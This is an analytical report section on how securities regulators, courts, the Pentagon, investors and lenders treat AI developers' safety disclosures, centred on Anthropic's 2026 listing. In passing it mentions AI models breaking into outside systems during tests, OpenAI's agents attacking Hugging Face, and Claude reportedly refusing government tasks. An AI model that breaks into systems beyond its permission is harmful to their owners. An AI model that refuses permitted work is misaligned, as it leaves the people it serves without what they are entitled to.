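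*Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) counts 56 comments in the staff's first letter to SpaceX and four rounds in all. In a Deloitte sample of 50 recent offerings, companies received 22 first-round comments on average and 45 at most. But other large, complex companies have received about as many or more, including the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase (55) and the Chinese retailer Alibaba (86), so the high count doesn't mean that the staff were unusually worried about Grok.

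The AI questions that Usvyatsky and McKenna highlight concern accounting and measurement. According to the National Law Review's *The SEC's Review of SpaceX*, SpaceX persuaded SEC staff that it could keep reporting its AI business as a single segment, so investors don't see Grok's profit or loss separately from what SpaceX earns by renting out computing power. The company also convinced the staff that its monthly user count was not a key performance indicator, because managers present the number for context and don't use it to run the business.

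On 29 May, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreement to rent computing power to Anthropic, then worth $1.25 billion a month. SEC rules require a company to file an ordinary business contract if the company depends on it substantially. The contract was worth nearly $45 billion over its full length but allowed cancellation on 90 days' notice. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by capefearadvisors, calculates that Anthropic had therefore firmly committed to only about $3.8 billion.

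The review had a clearer effect on how SpaceX described the limits on its liability. Between the confidential draft and the public filing, SpaceX expanded its account of arbitration, forum clauses and other limits on shareholder lawsuits, as the National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026) reported before the letters came out. The letters later showed that staff had asked about shareholder rights. Staff had also commented on the risk factors, but SpaceX's draft had already admitted that the company had already lost access to some markets. Reuters described that draft on 23 April, the day before staff sent their first comments.

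Comparing drafts reveals only the SEC staff comments that led to changes in the text. When a company persuades the staff to drop a request, as SpaceX did over its AI segment, the exchange appears only in the letters. If the staff asked Anthropic for a detection rate and accepted its reasons for refusing, investors who bought in November could not have known.

Outsiders can also ask the SEC to intervene. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to its chairman that the SpaceX offering appeared to pose "significant risks to ordinary investors" (Warren 2026, *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO*). She asked for a delay until the SEC had taken steps to protect them, according to Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*. SpaceX listed three days after the date of her letter. Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group complained that the filing did not mention the departure of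 xAI's co-founders, Bloomberg Government reported.

### Cases over exaggerated AI claims

The SEC's enforcement lawyers can act after a false claim has reached investors. Their early AI cases involved small companies that described technology they did not have or that barely worked.

| Case | What the company claimed | What the SEC alleged | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delphia, 2024 | Its AI used clients' data to guide investments | It had not built that capability | $225,000 penalty |
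| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, 2025 | Its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through orders | People had to help with most orders | Order to stop violations, with no penalty |
| Founder of Nate, 2025 | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Contractors completed them by hand | Civil suit and parallel criminal charges |

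Delphia and Global Predictions settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The Nate case matters for privately held developers because Nate was a private start-up that had raised more than $42 million from investors.

In all four cases, the SEC could compare a statement about the present with the company's own records. It could do the same if a developer said that every conversation passes through a classifier. It would have much more trouble challenging a claim that safeguards are "robust", because judges often treat vague praise as puffery, meaning sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on.

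The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought a case that bears more directly on whether a safeguard works. Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered scanners to schools. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless objects. One scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used to stab another student. Evolv agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine. Its claims concerned detections and false alarms, two measures that press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus do not include.

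### When "could" becomes misleading

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, are especially relevant to AI developers, many of which are based there.

Shareholders sued Alphabet for failing to disclose a flaw in its Google+ social network that had exposed the private data of up to 500,000 users. Google found the flaw in March 2018, and staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing it would attract regulators. Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A newspaper revealed the flaw that October. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the shareholders' main claims proceed, reasoning that warning of a risk as purely future can mislead investors if it has already materialised. Alphabet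 later settled for $350 million.

Facebook had warned investors that third parties might misuse its users' data, although it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained such data improperly. In 2019 it paid the SEC $100 million to settle a charge that it had presented this misuse as hypothetical. Shareholders sued separately. Facebook argued that its warning was about harm to its business, which had not yet happened at the time, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2023. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so courts elsewhere may still disagree. The Sixth Circuit, for example, has been more willing to treat such warnings as statements only about the future.

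A company may be safer from investor lawsuits if it says nothing about a risk than if it describes the risk incompletely. Macquarie Infrastructure owned storage tanks for a heavy fuel oil that a coming international rule on sulphur would largely drive off the market, and investors sued because it had not discussed the rule. In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Macquarie v. Moab* that private investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a "pure omission", even if an SEC rule required the information. An omission supports a suit under that rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading, which the Court called a half-truth. Justice Sotomayor likened a pure omission to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child saying only that he had dessert.

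*Macquarie* protects companies less when they first sell shares, because Section 11 covers such omissions. The SEC can enforce its disclosure rules in either case. Investors could therefore sue a developer for leaving a required fact about its safeguards out of its prospectus. The developer could avoid a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b) for leaving the same fact out of a later annual report, provided that the omission did not make any statement in that report misleading.

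Suppose a developer tells investors in its registration statement that its safeguards "could" fail:

| Facts when it wrote the warning | Probable legal position |
| --- | --- |
| It knew of no material failure, and there was none | An ordinary warning |
| Managers knew that a filter had been off for months | The warning could be misleading if the lapse was material |
| A filter had been off, but nobody had noticed | Hard to prove fraud, but a Section 11 claim is possible |
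| The developer described the lapse beside the warning | A claim that it hid the lapse would probably fail |

Anthropic's warning that people may inadvertently disable its safeguards looks most like the second row, since it already knew that its biological-weapons classifiers had missed eleven months of contractors' chats. A shareholder could argue that "may" presented something that had already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic could answer that it had published the lapse in its August Risk Report, that the gap had closed in April, and that contractors' chats were too small a part of its business for the lapse to be material. The August publication is the best of these answers, but it might not be enough, because a court could ask whether investors should have had to look outside the prospectus to learn of the lapse.

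Anthropic faces less legal risk over the models that broke into outside systems, because it disclosed those incidents in the filing as past events. In either case, a shareholder could recover damages only if the problem had lowered the share price.

### False reports and broken promises

Investors have had mixed results when suing over the safety of AI products. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders over statements about the company's self-driving software, partly because many of the statements concerned future plans. An AI developer's promise to improve its monitoring would also concern future plans.

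The case of the robotaxi company Cruise shows how a safety regulator can respond to a misleading report. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars struck a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety agency left out the dragging. The company paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty and, in a separate agreement with prosecutors, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. California also suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, which took its cars off the state's roads and almost certainly hurt the business more than the fines did.

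California's SB 53 could produce similar cases about frontier models, but the best-known accusation so far came from outside government. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to cover only models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

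The dispute shows that an ambiguous framework can give a developer a defence. California's attorney general does not have to announce an investigation under SB 53. State officials can also use older laws that are not specific to AI. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general used the state's consumer protection law to sue Character Technologies over harm to children.

### Inquiries and what they prove

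The FTC can demand information to study an industry or to build a case. Its September 2025 orders to seven companies about companion chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, were for a study. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission's wider inquiry in 2026 covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Anthropic has disclosed receiving a demand. Much like a subpoena, an FTC demand requires the company to produce the material or persuade the commission or a court to narrow the request. Investigators can therefore obtain internal test results and monitoring records that the company would not publish.

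If the FTC finds that a claim about safeguards is deceptive, it usually starts by ordering the company to stop making it. It can seek much larger penalties if the company breaks the order. The order can also give outsiders a more precise standard for judging the company's later statements than a general claim like "we take safety seriously" does.

xAI faces inquiries in several countries over Grok's sexualised images. Reuters lists continuing investigations in Canada, Britain, Brazil and California. In France, Musk ignored a summons from prosecutors in April 2026. Researchers estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images, while Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors. These statements don't necessarily contradict each other, because the estimate also covers images of adults and of people wearing some clothing. An investigator with access to the image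 logs could establish how many showed children and when managers knew about them.

The European Commission is examining Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. In January 2026 it ordered X to preserve documents about Grok, and later that month it opened formal proceedings. Under the AI Act, it can also request documents from developers and, since August 2026, fine those that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that overstates its safeguards to the Commission could be fined even if it never made the same claim to investors.

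An inquiry shows only that officials thought a question was worth asking. They may open one because they have seen strong evidence, because a newspaper story embarrassed the company, or because they want to understand a new product. The Ninth Circuit has held that the announcement of an investigation does not by itself show that a company's earlier statements were false, even if the share price falls on the news. The announcement can become useful evidence if a later disclosure confirms what investors feared.

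A closed inquiry does not clear the company, because the agency may have lacked staff, legal authority or enough evidence to win. A settlement reveals more, because officials usually publish their allegations, but companies often settle without admitting them. The most reliable findings come from trials and from admissions such as the one Cruise made to prosecutors.

Shareholders may not hear about an inquiry for months. SEC rules require companies to describe material legal proceedings, including any they know a government authority is contemplating, but courts have generally not required companies to announce every investigation. One developer may therefore disclose more inquiries than another because its lawyers judge materiality differently, not because it has behaved worse.

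### The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's safeguards

In most of these cases, officials suspected that a company had protected people less well than it claimed, but the US Department of War (the Pentagon) punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions it had openly described.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and six months later it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

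On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In early March, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Part of the concern is practical, because a commander whose model refuses an instruction during an operation may not have time to negotiate with the supplier. Elected officials and the law also already limit what the military may do, and in the government's view a private company should not add its own limits.

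Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to deal with hostile actors and that Hegseth had not found any malice on its part. It also said the government was retaliating against it for speaking publicly about AI safety. Anthropic had put its limits in the contract, unlike a saboteur, who hides a flaw from the buyer, and the Pentagon could have bought a different model.

Because the two statutes send challenges to different courts, Anthropic had to sue twice.

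| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | Section 3252, for military procurement | Section 4713, for procurement across the government |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government, by two votes to one |
| Are the usage limits a supply-chain risk? | No, good-faith contract limits are not sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Yes, training a model to refuse tasks can count as manipulating it |
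| Was the designation unlawful retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

The courts could reach different results on the supply-chain question without contradicting each other, because the statutes differ. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority in Washington decided that manipulation did not require a bad motive. The two courts' rulings on retaliation are harder to reconcile, since both were judging the government's response to the same dispute.

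The government dropped one of its original claims, that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. It also cited occasions when the model had reportedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

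All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and many describe this training in their system cards. If the training counts as manipulation under the ruling's reasoning, a system card could help the government show that a supplier meets part of the legal definition. The government would still have to find a significant risk, so the ruling does not automatically exclude every developer. But a company that wants military contracts now has a reason to describe its restrictions less plainly or adopt fewer of them.

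Anthropic had told investors that its public statements about AI risks might be used against it in litigation, and this has already happened. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank supporting the government cited the company's statements about the threats frontier models pose when urging the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case.

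Anthropic has also lost business because of the dispute. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation during the case but acknowledged that Anthropic faced some irreparable harm. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* says the evidence included cancelled federal contracts, lost business customers and billions of dollars in projected lost revenue. The government would not have to compensate Anthropic for those losses even if the company won. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and said customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Investors thus have to consider that a safeguard can lose a company money even when it works as intended.

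The government separately restricted exports of Anthropic's models. It lifted those restrictions in late June 2026, but the designation under Section 4713 remained in force. Governments generally use export controls to keep a capability from foreign users who might misuse it, whereas the Pentagon objected that Anthropic was not letting the government use its models in certain ways. A developer's access rules can therefore conflict with official policy by being either too loose or too strict.

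Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to have the same panel or the full court reconsider the ruling. According to The Vanguard USA, it argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a chance to respond. The majority had considered any procedural failures harmless because a fuller process would not have changed his decision. Anthropic also argued that the ruling exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

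Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless Anthropic wins a rehearing or a further appeal, contractors that use Claude in Pentagon work risk breaching their contracts, despite the company's victory in California.

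## How investors and lenders use the disclosures

Investors and lenders can act on a company's disclosures long before a court rules on them, by paying less for the shares, charging more interest or voting against management. Anthropic's offering in November 2026 was the first chance to see how US investors would price a company that does little except develop frontier models. So much other news moved the share price that nobody can tell how much the safety warnings affected it.

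### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

Private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Mint's *Anthropic IPO valuation*, citing Bloomberg and CNBC, reports how prospective buyers changed their estimates that autumn. They cut their estimates after a results briefing, which CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* dates to 14 October, and a subsequent market fall. The main safety warnings appeared on other dates.

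| Date in 2026 | Safety warnings | Financial and market news | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September to early October | Reuters describes warnings of existential risk in a draft | None linked to the estimate | Up to $2 trillion |
| 14 October | None | Anthropic briefs investors on its third quarter | $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion afterwards |
| 26 October | Public filing with 93 pages of risk factors | First-half accounts in the same filing | About $1.5 trillion still under discussion |
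| 5 November | None | Nasdaq 100 index falls 6.4% | $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, though some investors consider $1.1 trillion |
| 18 November | Final prospectus | Anthropic sets the price at $83 a share | About $1.5 trillion |

This order of events is evidence against the idea that the warnings lowered the valuation. The highest estimate came after the press had described the warnings, and the first cut came 12 days before the public filing. According to Mint's *Anthropic's 'largest IPO on record' ambition on hold?*, investors who wanted a discount cited Anthropic's losses and large spending commitments, and were waiting for its October revenue.

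These estimates are weak evidence, though. They come from conversations with reporters, and "up to $2 trillion" reflects the view of the most optimistic buyers. Prediction markets, where people bet real money, lowered their estimate of Anthropic's value by only about 4% in response to the third-quarter figures, according to thezvi. Estimates can also differ in which shares they count. The Paypers (2026) puts Anthropic's value at the end of its first trading day at $1.3 trillion counting existing shares, and $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. The $83 price implied about $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion by the same two methods.

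Demand was stronger than the early November estimates suggested. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Anthropic had set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, and it then charged 6% more than the top of that range. Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares, which raised $81.3 billion. The underwriters then used their option to buy more shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion.

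The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. They fell on the second day along with those of other AI companies, and on 24 November they closed below the offer price for the first time. finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026) gives a low of $73.85 the next day. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report, describes the recovery that followed.

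| Date | Closing price | Change | Other news around that day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% on the offer price | First day of trading |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% | Investors sell AI shares generally |
| 23 November | $87.64 | −1.4% | Nvidia reinstates its chief executive and its shares soar |
| 24 November | $81.90 | −6.5% | Filings from the previous evening show share sales by two founders |
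| 25 November | $82.79 | +1.1% | None reported |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | US share prices rise |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Anthropic delays training its next model; index funds prepare to buy |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% | Technology companies back a faster move to new encryption |
| 4 December | $126.00 | +4.1% | A report says OpenAI missed its revenue targets |

Anthropic's share price moved by an average of about 6% a day in the ten trading days after its debut, so a 2% change caused by a safety warning would have been impossible to detect. There is also no otherwise identical company that published the same accounts without the warnings, and the warnings were already familiar. Semafor's satirical *How do you price the end of the world?* (Semafor, 2026) was joking about extinction as a risk factor on 10 September.

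Index funds have to buy the shares in the index they track, regardless of the disclosures in the prospectus. *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that by the end of the year such funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer.

### What event studies have measured

Researchers often use an event study to isolate the effect of news on a company's share price. They estimate how the share normally moves with the market, and treat the rest of its movement around the news as an "abnormal return". If a share usually rises 3% when the market rises 2%, but falls 1% on such a day, its abnormal return is −4%. The sum over several days is the cumulative abnormal return. Researchers average the result over many companies or events, since any single price move might have another cause.

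*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies the method to major model releases. It ranks companies by how strongly their share prices respond to a measure of AI use, then compares the most and least responsive companies over short periods around each release. It separates releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI from those by other developers. The results support the view that the ranking reflects how sensitive companies' share prices are to economically important AI news.

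*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) presents exploratory findings on three events in early 2026, including news about what Anthropic's agents could do. It covers the period from the day before each event to the day after. Around 24 February, share prices fell most at companies whose revenue was most exposed to faster modernisation. Trading in both technology service vendors and the control group was roughly double its expected level. Investors were therefore paying attention to many companies but marking down only some.

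Both studies measure how news about AI capabilities affects other companies' shares. There appears to be no published event study of AI incidents, risk disclosures or safety announcements at frontier developers, and there has been little data for one. OpenAI and Hugging Face were private when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic was still private when it disclosed its test breaches. Alphabet and Microsoft have long price records, but the effect of a minor incident in one AI product would be hard to detect in the share price of the whole company.

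Anthropic's first weeks on the market can only illustrate how hard it is to link share price moves to disclosures. Its shares fell 1.4% on 23 November, when it loosened its data retention rule, while other AI shares rallied, so the abnormal return was probably negative. But Anthropic had announced the change in September, so investors had already had two months to react.

The next potentially informative date is about 17 December, when the SEC can start releasing its correspondence about Anthropic's prospectus. If the letters reveal something about safeguards, the market's reaction will again be hard to separate from its reaction to other events. Existing holders can sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December, and Anthropic might join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, according to finanzen.at.

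### How a chance of catastrophe changes value

A formula shows how much a catastrophe warning should matter to someone who believes it. If a company will pay its owners 1 next year and the payment then grows at a constant rate forever, the company is worth 1 divided by the gap between the discount rate (the yearly return investors demand) and the growth rate. With a gap of 4 percentage points, it is worth 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25.

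If the company also has a 1% chance each year of being wiped out, expected payments grow about one point more slowly, because each payment arrives only if the company has survived until then. The gap widens to 5 points, and the value falls by a fifth, to about 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20.

The size of the loss depends on how far ahead investors look. In *Anthropic*, an analyst note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) assumes a 12% return on the shares and 3% long-run growth, a gap of 9 percentage points.

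| Yearly chance of total loss | Value with a 4-point gap | Value with a 9-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25 | 11.1 |
| 0.1% | 24.4 | 11.0 |
| 1% | 20 | 10 |
| 5% | 11.1 | 7.1 |

The same 1% danger reduces the company's value by a fifth in the first case and a tenth in the second, because investors who demand a high return already give little weight to distant profits. The 12% return may also include some compensation for the chance of failure, in which case an analyst who added the danger again would count it twice.

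Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills humans within a decade, or slightly over 1% a year. If the danger stayed at 1% a year for ten years and then disappeared, a company otherwise worth 25 would be worth about 23. So an investor could share much of his fear and still pay a high price for Anthropic.

This calculation gives the value of one company. Share prices also depend on the other investments available, and a catastrophe that destroyed everything would leave those worthless too. Suppose Anthropic and a supermarket chain are each worth 25, and both fall to 20 because they face the same 1% danger of such a catastrophe. An investor who sells Anthropic to buy the supermarket chain still faces that danger, so it gives her no reason to prefer one to the other.

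Fear of a catastrophe might still shift relative prices a little. A fast-growing company with a 4-point gap between its discount rate and its growth rate would lose a larger share of its value than a mature company with a 9-point gap, because more of its value lies in the distant future. If the fear were widely shared, it should also push up long-term interest rates, since people would want more compensation for waiting. But inflation, government borrowing and other factors also move interest rates, so rates are a poor measure of that fear.

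If the 1% danger applies only to Anthropic, say from a lawsuit that would bankrupt it, Anthropic falls to 20 and the supermarket stays at 25. Investors can avoid the risk by switching to other shares, so Anthropic's price falls relative to the market. Regulators can therefore learn something from prices about how investors judge a developer's own liability, but very little about how they judge the risk of human extinction.

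### What lenders charge for

Lenders have more reason than shareholders to worry about a ruinous liability. Both lose money if a risky release bankrupts Anthropic, but if the release doubles the company's profits, shareholders gain while lenders still receive only their interest.

When Anthropic made its offering, its only published credit rating came from Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller rival of the three main rating agencies. In June 2026, KBRA rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade, with a positive outlook. CoinGape reports that the rating covers about $4.4 billion of junior debt in a $35 billion deal to finance AI chips, and that KBRA worked from limited data. KBRA had revenue, adjusted operating income and Anthropic's own forecasts, but not enough data for a full financial model, so its analysts used a risk-scoring system. They completed the rating four months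 before Anthropic published its risk factors.

In that deal, the chip company Broadcom guaranteed the senior debt, which paid 5.75%, while holders of the junior debt bore the risk of Anthropic defaulting and received 8.5%. If lenders expected to recover nothing in a default and wanted the extra interest only to cover their expected losses, the difference would imply a yearly default risk of about 2.5%. The difference mostly reflects the risk of Anthropic failing alone, because a catastrophe that also ruined Broadcom would hit both kinds of debt. But it covers every way that Anthropic could fail alone, and the most obvious is running out of money.

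Later lenders wanted higher yields. CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO* describes a $63 billion deal in which the junior debt yielded over 10%. Morningstar DBRS, another rating agency, rated that debt BB, one step below KBRA's grade. Each extra percentage point of interest on the deal's $18 billion of junior debt costs $180 million a year.

Lenders again gave financial reasons. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says bond-fund managers expected a double-B rating from the main agencies because Anthropic had committed to spend about $900 billion. Nearly $70 billion of that is due within 12 months. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) quotes a portfolio manager who also cites the company's short history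 and the overlap between its suppliers and its investors.

Anthropic's credit rating affects how much interest it pays and who may lend to it. The Business Times reports that the interest rate on Anthropic's $15 billion credit line ranges from 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark for an A rating to 1.25 points above it for BBB−, the lowest investment grade. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, that difference would cost $75 million a year. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* puts the US market for investment-grade corporate bonds at $8.6 trillion and the market for riskier ones at $1.7 trillion. None of the reported loan terms depends on a safety metric, such as how often a filter fails.

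Safety could still affect a rating indirectly. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more heavily on a single business than SpaceX does. If a government suspended Claude for three months, Anthropic would lose about $17 billion of revenue at its third-quarter pace. According to NDTV Profit, it had about $96 billion in cash, excluding the proceeds of its offering, so it could survive that loss. A longer suspension would be more dangerous because most of its costs would continue.

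A company can receive a good credit rating while under investigation over AI safety. Reuters reported in June that all three main agencies had rated SpaceX investment grade, with stable outlooks, although several governments were investigating sexualised images made with Grok. GlobalCapital reports that SpaceX had $94 billion of cash against $66 billion of liabilities, so the agencies may have concluded that it could afford any fine.

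KBRA's guidance on loans for AI chips and data centres, *AI Compute Infrastructure* (2026), also leaves out model safety. The factors it lists include lasting cash flow, contract terms, power costs and how quickly the hardware becomes outdated. Leaving out safety is reasonable for a loan secured on chips, because the lender can rent them to another developer if the first one fails.

### Analysts, surveys and votes

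Analysts who recommend shares also concentrate on growth. Rolfes scores AI companies on revenue quality (25%), capital efficiency (20%), governance (20%), durability of competitive advantage (20%) and independence in computing power (15%). He gives Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 and OpenAI 4.8. He has no safety category, and Anthropic's safety commitments count mainly under governance, where he considers its legal status and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. He gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance but thought the prospectus could reduce this to 5.5, which would lower its overall score by half a point. Two developers with the same finances and governance but very different filters could therefore get the same score.

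Most stockbrokers recommended buying Anthropic's shares. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026) counted 12 recommendations to buy and one to hold. Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Slips Below IPO Price In Premarket* summarises three of the brokers' reports, in which analysts cite Anthropic's leading models, business customers and access to new markets. It mentions two concerns, competition and computing costs. Brokers' price targets ranged from $120 to $300, so their disagreement about growth affected the price far more than a 1% yearly risk would, since that would lower it by only 10% or 20%.

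Nobody appears to have published a proper survey of what investors thought of the safety warnings, and press interviews are a weak substitute. Robert Pavlik of Dakota Wealth said in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) that investors did not think anything was inherently wrong with Anthropic and were sceptical of the market. He may be right, but reporters had asked about a fall in the share price, and investors might answer differently if asked what a large safety failure would cost. A useful survey would ask investors how likely they think such a failure is, how large a loss they would expect from it, and whether they have read the risk factors.

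Shareholder votes offer no evidence about Anthropic yet, because it has not held an annual meeting as a listed company. Under rules the SEC adopted in 2020, an investor must hold shares for at least a year before putting a proposal on the ballot, so someone who first bought in the offering would have to wait until November 2027.

Even a popular proposal could fail, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters. If they opposed a proposal to publish filter failure rates and 60% of the other votes supported it, the official result would be about 30% in favour. A reader would have to exclude the founders' votes to learn what outside investors want. Support can be substantial where no founder has such control. In 2024, about 37% of votes at Apple backed a proposal for a report on its use of AI, although Apple is not a frontier developer and the proposal did not concern catastrophic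 risk.

### Whether markets reward safety

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has argued that the market will reward safe AI. The argument applies most directly to customers, since a hospital or bank has good reason to prefer a model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes. Investors would then value safety because it brings in revenue.

Events on 30 November seemed to support her. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No particular incident had prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and planned to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according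 to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, adding about $190 billion to its market value. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) linked the jump to the announcement.

But the index provider MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track them had to buy its shares. *Anthropic Aktie* also mentions a brokerage's forecast of strong revenue growth. The report says investors took the delay as a sign of strength, whereas MarketBeat classed it as neutral news and listed revenue growth and the MSCI change as positive. A jump in minute-by-minute prices just after the announcement might help to settle this disagreement. Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, too few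 to establish how they normally move with the market.

Investors could also have welcomed the delay without valuing safety much. Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace is about $8 billion, less than 1% of what Anthropic was worth, and a delay in training would not stop sales of existing models. Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. If rivals did so, every developer might spend less on computing power, which would please shareholders for financial reasons.

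Three days later the shares rose another 8.3%. finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026) links part of the rise to Anthropic's cryptography research, which had attracted attention after the US National Security Agency urged a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. A safety regulator might see the same research as a reason to restrict access to the model. Within a week, investors seem to have welcomed both a delay for safety and evidence of a potentially harmful capability.

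A high price is only weak evidence for the opposing view, that investors skip the warnings because they regard them as boilerplate. The Korea Times calculates the price at about 40 times the past year's sales, which suggests that buyers weren't frightened. But they may have read the warnings and judged the risks small, or known about them for months, or accepted that a global catastrophe would ruin their other investments too.

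Safety commitments could lower a valuation. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that some investors might discount the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. An investor who expects the company to give up profits for safety should pay less for the shares, unless she also expects safety to prevent larger losses.

An unexpected disclosure would help distinguish between these explanations better than another general warning. If a listed developer disclosed, on a day with little other news, that its filters had missed half of all dangerous requests, and its share price barely moved, that would be good evidence that investors do not much care how well safeguards work. A sharp fall would show that they care about at least the commercial consequences. OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 would help, because researchers could then compare the share prices of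 two specialist developers when only one reports a failure.
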